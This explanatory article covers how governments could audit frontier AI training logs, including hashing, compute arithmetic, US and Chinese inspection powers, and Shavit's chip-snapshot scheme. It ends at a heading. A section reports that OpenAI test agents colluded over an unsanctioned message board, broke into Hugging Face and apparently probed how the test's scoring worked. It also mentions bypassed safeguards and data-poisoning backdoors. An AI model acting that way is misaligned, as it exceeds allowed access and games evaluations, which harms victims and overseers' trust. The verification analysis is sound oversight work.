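# Government audit of AI training logs in the United States and China, and whether each country could verify the other

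## What a training log records and what an auditor must be able to prove

An audit of AI training logs is an inspection of the records a company keeps while training an AI model, to find out what it trained, on which data and with how much computing power. The inspector may be the company's own government, a foreign government or a body shared by several governments. Interest centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and on the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest of them. Each government has some power to question companies at home, but trusting a record from the other country is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, think that states could eventually check each other's large-scale AI work, but that many of the necessary technologies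 do not yet exist or have not yet faced serious attack.

### What a training run leaves behind

A model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which are close to random at the start of a training run. The training program feeds in a batch of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. The program measures the error, called the loss, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce it, adjusts all the weights slightly, and takes the next batch. Each round is called a step. Later stages train the model on tasks instead of plain text, but the loop is similar. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in FLOP.

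At frontier scale, thousands of chips share each step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, describes such a run in unusual detail. Meta trained its largest model, with 405 billion weights, on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a schedule of 1.2 million steps. During the run, engineers raised the number of tokens per step from 4 million to 8 million and then to 16 million. They also increased the share of non-English and mathematical text and cut back sources that turned out to be poor. Over one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, or between eight and nine times a day. Of those stops, 47 were for planned work and the rest were due to failures, most often of a chip. A log of a run this size that showed no stops would deserve suspicion.

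The training log is all the records that a training run leaves. A scheduler records which machines ran which job, and when. The training program records its own progress. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), which describes a small Romanian language model, lists the usual items as losses, the size of the weight changes the program computes, the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), processing speed, memory use and the model's configuration. The program also periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights. In *Pramana* (2026), another small project, each checkpoint carries an identifier for the exact version of the code, and the training scripts record the random seeds, the starting values from which a program generates its "random" choices. Repeating a stretch of training requires both the code version and the seeds. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language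 Models* (2026) would add human decisions to the log, such as who approved the run and who waived a rule about a data source.

Engineers keep most of these records to find faults. Meta's system recorded every communication between chips, but into a buffer that holds only recent events, so an auditor who wanted the full record would have to ask for it before the run began. Records can also be lost by accident. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes a project that kept a careful ledger of its files and still lost most of one training curve after step 19,000. The online tracking service no longer returned the run, the local copy was missing, and 74 readings survived in scattered logs. A gap therefore does not prove concealment, so any audit regime has to specify in advance what companies must keep and for how long.

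### Who would want to read it

A government may want its own companies' training logs because without them it has to rely on what the companies tell it. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI after several incidents in which their models had broken into websites, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Training records could help show when a dangerous behaviour first appeared and what the company knew when it carried on. Access is patchy in both countries. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a November 2026 article in the Slovenian daily Delo, no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and many of China's best technical experts work in research institutes that have no authority to examine a company's internal logs.

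A rival government has other reasons, and the most immediate is suspicion of theft. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, which means training models on the output of American ones, and that Beijing called the charge groundless. A trustworthy list of training data would be direct evidence in that dispute, so neither side has much incentive to hand one over.

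The longer-term reason is a possible agreement to limit AI development. A state that limits its own development while its rival does not may fall behind, so it will want evidence before it accepts a limit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the total FLOP of a training run, the kinds of data in it, and the training algorithms as examples of what a treaty might restrict. A log can provide evidence on all three. Even a perfect log would not show whether a model under a given FLOP limit is safe, which Baker and colleagues stress is a separate problem.

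### Four questions for the auditor

Writers on verification use two terms from computer security, "prover" for the party whose activity is examined and "verifier" for the party that examines it. When a prover hands over a training log, the verifier has to determine whether the record came from the machines it names, whether anyone has altered it since, whether it describes the computation that took place, and whether it covers all the training that took place.

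Cryptography deals well with alteration, partly with origin, and hardly at all with the other two.

Suppose one line of a training log reads "Step 19,000, 8,192 chips, 16 million tokens, loss 1.87." On Monday the company runs this line through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The common function SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint, whatever the size of the file. The company sends the fingerprint to the auditor and keeps the line to itself. On Friday the auditor demands the line, runs the same function on it and compares the two fingerprints. If someone at the company has changed 8,192 chips to 4,096 in the meantime, the fingerprints will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that produces the original fingerprint. The fingerprint sent on Monday is called a commitment because it binds the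 company to a record without revealing it.

Because the line is so short, the auditor could work out its contents on Tuesday by trying every plausible loss and chip count until one combination produced the right hash. To prevent this, the company adds a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveals the string along with the line on Friday.

Verification depends on the order of events as well as the mathematics. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme for checking outsourced training in which the contractor commits to saved states from the whole run before it learns which intervals the checkers will examine. If it knew the sample beforehand, it could do only those intervals properly.

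Real logs have millions of lines, but a company need not send a hash for each. It can hash the lines in pairs, then hash the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until one remains, called the Merkle root. To reveal one line out of a million later, the company supplies that line and about twenty intermediate hashes, from which the auditor can recompute the root. Another method is to link the hashes in a chain. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger in which each entry holds a step number, the identities of the documents in the batch, test results and a commitment to the weights. The program hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash, so a change to an early entry alters every later hash.

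None of this identifies who made a record, so the prover also adds a digital signature. It computes the signature from the record with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the company signs Monday's hash, it cannot plausibly deny on Friday that it sent the hash. But the company's signature doesn't show which machine produced the record. To show that, the key would have to be inside the chip, and the evidence would be only as reliable as the key's protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that individual chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a hash of it, and sign it, and estimates that this could take one to five years to develop.

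The more serious limit is that a company can hash a false log entry and later produce the same entry, and the hashes will match. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges this limit in its own ledger, which protects the integrity of the evidence but does not establish whether the computation ran correctly. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, attribute the difficulty to training itself. Two runs of the same program on the same data generally do not give bit-for-bit identical weights, so an auditor cannot tell from a checkpoint's hash whether the declared procedure produced the checkpoint. The main remedy is to rerun a sample of the recorded steps and check whether the results are close enough to those recorded, which is the idea behind a scheme that the researcher Yonadav Shavit published in 2023.

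Completeness is harder still to prove, because the developer must show that no undeclared training took place. A flawless log of one run is no evidence about a second run in another building. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of declarations and the absence of undeclared training as separate goals, and argue that a verification regime is about as strong as the weaker of the two. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one approach, compute accounting, for a developer who claims never to have exceeded a FLOP limit. The developer accounts for every job in its data centres, then shows that none contributed to a forbidden run and that the jobs together add up to the centres' full capacity. This works only for data centres that the verifier knows about.

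### Auditing a company and verifying a state

Inside one country, the company is the prover and the government is the verifier, with courts, fines and the ability to question staff. Between states, the prover may be a government that answers for its companies, and no court has authority over it. If a Chinese or American company breaks an agreed limit, the verifier must also decide whether the company deceived its government or acted with its help. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report, since a host government can reasonably expect to notice a violation on its territory before foreigners do. Its silence would then be evidence against it. That seems a usable rule of thumb, though a government with weak oversight of its own industry would also look guilty. Each state would usually be prover and verifier at once, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International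 AI Governance*.

The two governments could run parallel audits, in which each audits its own companies and reports the result to the other, or joint audits, in which both governments or a shared body examine the evidence from each country. Sheehan (2026) argues for working "in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic approach in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. In a parallel audit, no foreigner sees a log, but each government would receive the other's findings with no independent way to answer any of the four questions about the underlying records.

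A joint audit supplies those means but could expose secrets. The weights, data and code in a full log are the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a state may regard some of them as military secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security. The technical proposals mostly try to ease it by having a computer that both sides have inspected process the evidence and release very little, perhaps only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant".

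### Checking the size of a run

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agreement requires companies to declare any run of 10^26 FLOP or more, and that a company declares one of exactly that size. Its chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. This is a realistic rate: an H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 a second in the number format that Meta used, and Meta's run achieved 38 to 43 percent of the theoretical maximum. Then

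10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days.

The auditor can approach the same total from the model's side. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. The total is therefore about 6 × weights × tokens. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI hardware, applies this to Chinchilla, an earlier model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and gets 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. If the model in the example has one trillion weights, it must have trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. The log should then contain entries like these:

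| Log entry | Value in the example | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule | 29,000 chips for 100 days | Gives 2.9 million chip-days |
| Model configuration, confirmed by the size of a checkpoint | 1 trillion weights | Gives 6 trillion FLOP per token |
| Processing speed | 67 tokens a second per chip | Multiplied by FLOP per token, gives 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second |
| Batch size at each step, and number of steps | 16 million tokens, 1.04 million steps | Gives 16.7 trillion tokens, hence 10^26 FLOP |

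The batch size has to come from every step, since companies change it during a run, as Meta did.

Published figures pass this sort of test. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes Meta as saying that an earlier model processed 380 tokens a second on each of 2,048 chips and took about 21 days to train on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying the speed by the number of chips and the training time gives 1.41 trillion tokens. But a forger can also make the numbers in a false log agree. The check is more convincing when one of the numbers also has a source outside the company's files, such as chip deliveries or electricity use. Meta noticed that its data centre's power draw changed by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or resumed together, and a change that large is hard to hide from a meter.

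An agreement would also have to define which computation it counts. *MLSYSIM* gives two utilisation figures for PaLM, a large Google model: 57.8 percent and 46.2 percent of the chips' maximum. The higher figure includes work that the formula leaves out, such as recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Counting that work makes the run a quarter larger, so a company near the limit would prefer to leave it out.

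Lost time leaves a wider margin. Meta reported that useful training filled more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. If the company in the example lost a tenth of its time, its schedule would show 3.2 million chip-days, including about 320,000 not accounted for by training. At the full rate, those 320,000 chip-days amount to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who checked only the totals and accepted a tenth as ordinary downtime could therefore overlook enough computing power for a frontier training run from 2024.

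## What American and Chinese authorities can already inspect

The arithmetic on chips and tokens is useful only to someone who can obtain the training log. In the United States, no federal official has a general right to it outside a specific investigation. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms once a company offers a service to the public, but no rule entitles an outside evaluator to remain in a Chinese laboratory while a model is training.

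### The American reporting duty of 2023

For almost fifteen months, the United States required companies to declare large training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, applied to planned or ongoing runs of more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to describe how they protected the training process, say who owned and held the weights, and hand over their safety test results. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second (about 100,000 H100 chips at their theoretical maximum) also had to declare its location and capacity.

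The two thresholds would have required developers to report some training runs but not the clusters used for them. A run slightly larger than the earlier example would have been reportable, but its 29,000 chips would have fallen well short of a reportable cluster. Officials would have received the developer's report on the run, but no logs and no separate declaration of hardware to compare it with.

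President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes another order soon afterwards directing senior officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

### Federal powers since June 2026

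The current federal arrangement is voluntary and focuses more on the model than on how the company made it. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order may not be read as creating a compulsory licence, and it does not mention training records.

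An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The detailed framework behind the order is confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it. A Chinese official cannot tell what an American review covers if the review's rules are secret.

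Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Lutnick's order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

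Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

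The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The order's legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to have the order set aside.

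Lutnick exempted a list of trusted American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help government testers, and computing power for joint research. That list does not include training logs, but the full terms are secret. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

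So the department obtained cooperation without any law that entitled it to inspect. An agency that can take a product off the market could probably ask for training records as a condition of letting it return. But the agency would ask only when it chose to, under confidential terms, and the company could challenge its authority in court. That is a poor basis for regular audits and a worse one for reassuring another country. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI can also compel the companies to produce documents, but they too follow an incident.

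### State laws on audits

Illinois has gone furthest towards regular inspection. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law in July 2026 and applies to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents it has published in redacted form.

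Whether "reasonably necessary" covers a training log will depend on what the developer has promised in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on these frameworks. If the developer has promised a safety test each time a run doubles in size, the auditor would need job schedules and checkpoint dates to check that the tests happened on time. The auditor could finish without opening the log if the developer has promised only a test before release.

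Illinois will see much less than the auditor. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and send them to the Illinois emergency management agency and the attorney general within 30 days of receiving the audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision explicitly entitling any state body to the unredacted report. The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a court might obtain it later. Developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally, and report safety incidents within 72 hours or, in some cases, 24, according to Cooley (2026).

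Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Even for the smallest company covered, those sums are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, so bad publicity from an audit may deter more than the fine. There is also a shortage of auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Act relies on a profession that does not yet exist.

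California's newest laws address that shortage. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems against state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards of independence and integrity. CIO Dive describes the two laws as a framework for outside evaluation but does not report any requirement that developers undergo one. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, a state agency would approve organisations with proven expertise, and those organisations would do the auditing. The state would know who the auditors were and how they qualified, but it would have no right to the logs they read.

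### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The two-page document commits companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) "during training and deployment". An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator are each to check that the monitoring works and report to an independent committee of the company's board, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

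The words "during training" go further than anything in the June order, but the reports go only to the companies' boards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could each pass an audit that examined different things. The accord creates no legal duty either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding.

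Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more demanding proposal in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which was to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, describes this as employee-level access to the training process, with reviews that start when the model demonstrates specified dangerous abilities. The evaluator could test whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold before the company continued. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Neither company's promise gives a government a right to enter.

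Employee-level access would help with several of the auditor's problems. An evaluator who watched the scheduler assign jobs would not have to wonder later whether the company had rewritten the schedule. The evaluator could also ask an engineer why a run stopped, or pick a checkpoint and test it the same day. But large companies restrict what their own staff can see, so an evaluator with an ordinary employee's permissions might never learn of a confidential project. The value of this access would depend largely on whether the evaluator could demand a list of every job on every cluster, and on whom the evaluator was free to tell.

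### What METR found in OpenAI's records

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has already examined a large body of a company's internal records. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs, to complete a task.) METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

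That is a lot to learn about motive from records, and it suggests that outsiders with good access can reconstruct complicated events. One person reading an item a minute for eight hours a day would need about five months to read 70,000 items, and METR published about six weeks after the attack. Any audit on this scale needs a large team, a sampling method or software to sort the material, and an auditor who relies on software must also trust the software.

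The case is a weaker guide to auditing a training run. The agents left messages in readable language, whereas most of a training log is numbers. METR is a private body that cannot compel anyone to produce documents, so it depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and reading the records a company supplies cannot prove that they are complete. Most importantly, investigators could compare OpenAI's files with an account from the victim, Hugging Face. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A secret training run has no such victim, so there may be no outside records to compare with the developer's.

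### China's rules for public services

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in July 2023. Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, the rules its human labellers followed and how its algorithms work. The provider must also supply any technical help and data needed for the inspection. The list of what providers must explain ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", so a regulator could arguably demand job schedules and chip use as well, though neither appears in the article.

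Even the listed items, together with the number of weights, would allow a rough estimate of the computing power used in training. But dataset size is only a starting point, because training on the same data twice takes twice the computing power.

Before launch, Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment, and its provider to file details of the algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard from the national cybersecurity committee, TC260, the assessor reads at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. This is a sensible test of whether a collection is broadly clean, but it would be a poor way to enforce a treaty's ban on a particular dataset. If the forbidden material made up one item in 100,000, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 4 percent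 chance of including any of it.

Under Article 21 of the Measures, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, if the provider refuses or the breach is serious, suspend a service. But Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Measures therefore don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research or one that a military laboratory trains for its own use. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights for download may not clearly count as providing a service either. That would be a considerable gap, because Chinese companies have released many of their best models this way.

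TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes closer to the concerns of American AI companies. It lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao stresses that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to ongoing access.

A Chinese developer with no public service could finish a 100-day training run before its first compulsory contact with regulators, which comes at the pre-launch assessment. If the developer already had a chatbot on the market, inspectors could visit during the run, but they would be there to examine the chatbot. An American developer could finish the same run before the voluntary 30-day period of government access began. In both countries, officials would have to reconstruct the run from whatever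 records the company had kept.

| Matter | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No standing federal right; Illinois auditors can see it from 2028 if the audit requires it | Regulators can inspect it for public services |
| Chip use and total FLOP | No federal reporting duty since January 2025 | Not named in the Interim Measures, though their list is open-ended |
| Review before release | Voluntary federal access for up to 30 days | Compulsory assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion |
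| Access during training | Voluntary external audit under the Accord; company pledges on embedded evaluators | Guidance to developers; no continuing right for an outside evaluator |
| Models kept inside a company | Summaries of risk to Illinois every three months | Outside the Interim Measures |
| Penalties | Fines of up to $3 million in Illinois; export licences imposed by private letter | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

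### An auditor who answers to the other side

The parallel audits that Sheehan's suggestion implies would build on these systems. But a domestic audit depends on the government wanting to know the truth. The auditor would be working for the cheating party if the state had ordered a secret training run, or had learned of one and liked the results.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much damage this does. Suppose American analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that China is hiding a forbidden run, and that Chinese auditors would catch nine in ten runs that a company hid from its own government. If companies were the only possible cheats, a clean report would reduce the analysts' estimate to about 2 percent. Now suppose that half of all hidden runs would have the state's backing, and that the auditors would report none of those. A hidden run would then escape in 0.5 × 0.1 +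 0.5 × 1 = 55 percent of cases, and after a clean report the estimate would be

(0.2 × 0.55) ÷ (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) ≈ 12 percent.

If the auditors improved enough to catch 99 company runs in 100, the figure would fall only to 11 percent. Beyond a certain point, better domestic auditing therefore does almost nothing to reassure a rival, which worries about the cases the auditor would choose not to report. Chinese analysts could make the same calculation about the United States. They would notice that the National Security Agency decides which models count as frontier models, and that the government helps choose the first users.

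An audit report can be true and still omit important training runs. A Chinese official could truthfully report that every service covered by the Interim Measures had passed inspection while a military laboratory trained a larger model elsewhere. The Illinois audit covers companies above a revenue threshold, so it would miss a government laboratory, which has no revenue. Each state would need to know what the other's auditors were forbidden to inspect before relying on their reports.

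A foreign government's word is weak evidence, so the best defence of parallel audit depends on making the reports checkable. Under a shared standard, both auditors would have to publish the same kinds of figures for every large run, such as chip-days, tokens and dates. A state that wanted to hide a run would then have to publish specific false numbers and keep them consistent with chip deliveries and electricity use, which the other state may be able to estimate for itself. Even if parallel audit did nothing to stop states deceiving each other, domestic auditors would still catch companies that deceive their own governments, using powers and local knowledge that a foreign inspector lacks.

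In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes a form of shared standards in which a neutral technical body would set tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would certify models before release. He suggests that China might adopt a similar system or use the American one. This could work well for models with public weights, because a government that doubts a result can download the model and repeat the test. However, it cannot download the history of a training run, and a model that is never released would not be tested.

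Exchanging auditors would address divided loyalty more directly. Each country's audit team would include an expert from the other country, who could choose which records to examine. Both countries' rules would obstruct this. The June letter to Anthropic treated access by a foreign employee inside the United States as an export that needed a licence. By the same reasoning, a Chinese auditor would need one too. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires inspectors to protect state and commercial secrets and forbids unlawful disclosure. An agreement would have to make exceptions to both countries' rules at a time when, as MacCarthy notes, Chinese authorities have told users to remove Anthropic's models for fear of American surveillance.

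Auditors from a third country might arouse less fear of spying. As a partial precedent, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested the safeguards of Fable 5, an American frontier model, before its release, according to Anthropic's June statement. But Britain is a close American ally, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept it as neutral. A usable panel would probably need members whom each side could veto, and they would have to come from an auditing profession that Illinois is still waiting to see develop.

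Foreign or neutral auditors would remove much of the doubt about whom the auditor serves. But they would still depend on the host country to declare its sites, and a skilled team could still give them a log fabricated to satisfy them. Detecting a fabricated log requires checking the computation itself, such as by re-running samples of it, as Shavit proposed.

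## Shavit's 2023 scheme for checking a training log

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presented the first full design for verifying rules on large training runs. Shavit intended it both for governments checking their own companies and for rivals such as the United States and China checking each other. He assumed that a developer would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply, and that it might have a state's hackers working for it. The paper is a plan and lists problems that it leaves unsolved. Several later proposals build on it.

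### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights and updates it at every training step. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would occasionally pause the chip, copy the slice to the developer's own storage, and keep a hash of the slice on the chip. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. The timing has to be random, because a developer who could predict a snapshot could make sure the chip held something harmless at that moment.

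The developer keeps a training transcript in the data centre, a log complete enough for someone else to repeat the run. It contains the code, settings, random seeds, training data in order of use, and regular checkpoints. The developer must be able to match every snapshot with a transcript, even for small and harmless runs, because a snapshot of a slice of the weights does not show how long the training run lasted.

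Inspectors then pick chips at random from a register of chips and their owners. The scheme does not cover chips missing from the register. Inspectors visit each selected chip or have it sent to a neutral site, check its serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. Chips can also sign statements about their own software, a technique called attestation, but Shavit does not rely on it alone because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections. Doing so usually leaves damage that an inspector can see.

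An inspector is likely to detect a large run by checking only a few chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, and 29,000 of them have spent 100 days on a forbidden run. Almost all of those 29,000 will hold a snapshot from the run. If an inspector checks seven chips at random, the chance of finding at least one such snapshot is about 91 percent (1 − 0.71^7). Snapshots from before the run passed the agreed limit don't prove a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

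Catching smaller runs hidden anywhere in the world takes far more work. Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to make about 232,000 chip checks a year, which would take about 232 people at 1,000 checks each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

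Deciding which chips must take snapshots is a harder problem. The same chips run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that work from training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer allowed inspectors to monitor, and a suspicious rival would consider that a large exception.

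### Re-executing a segment

A snapshot's hash ties a chip to a set of weights, but the transcript that supposedly explains those weights could still be false. Repeating the whole run would be a strong test, but it would take another 29,000 chips for 100 days. Shavit borrowed a less compute-intensive test from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, who had devised it partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model.

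The verifier takes two neighbouring checkpoints, say those at steps 19,000 and 20,000. It loads the first, reruns the training with the recorded batches and settings, and compares the resulting weights with the second checkpoint. If the batches or settings in the transcript are false, or if nobody did the computation, the weights should differ. The verifier can test any such segment on its own, because each training step depends only on the current state of the program and the next batch.

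Jia and colleagues rerun the segments in which the weights changed most. A cheater could predict which segments those are, so choosing segments at random is safer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapted the method to check what data a model learned from, which is closer to what a government would want to know.

The rerun needs the developer's weights and data. To keep them secret, Shavit would use a "trusted cluster", a computer that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first commits to the transcript by handing over its hashes. After the verifier chooses which segments to check, the developer loads the files into the cluster, which compares them with the hashes, reruns the segments and reports "passed" or "failed". The same cluster could check whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance by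 testing the final model's abilities.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments in a transcript are false. A segment picked at random is honest with probability 1 − f, and n independent picks are all honest with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 percent of segments are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Reaching the same confidence would take 29 checks if 10 percent of segments were false, and about 3,000 if 0.1 percent were. The formula does not depend on the size of the run.

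The formula assumes that the developer committed to every checkpoint before learning which ones the verifier would pick, and that neither side could influence the draw. It also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If reruns exposed only half of the false segments, the chance of detection would fall from 95 percent to 78 percent. The formula does not cover a run that the developer never recorded.

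The computing and storage needed for checking depend on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. The 10^26 FLOP run in the first section had about 1.04 million steps. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps divides the run into 1,040 segments, and checking 300 of them repeats 29 percent of the run. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, 300 checks repeat only 2.9 percent, but the developer has to store 10,400 checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes 2 terabytes, so all of them take about 21 petabytes. The developer also needs to store the running averages that most training programs use to calculate their updates, because a rerun needs them too.

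This kind of sampling works better for checking limits on computing power than for checking bans on particular data. One percent of the example run is 10^24 FLOP, more than Chinchilla's entire training used, and a developer who misreported that much would probably get caught. A developer who falsified only one of the 10,400 segments would have a 2.9 percent chance of being caught. One segment could be enough to do harm, since Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few items of data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

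### Why an honest rerun may not match

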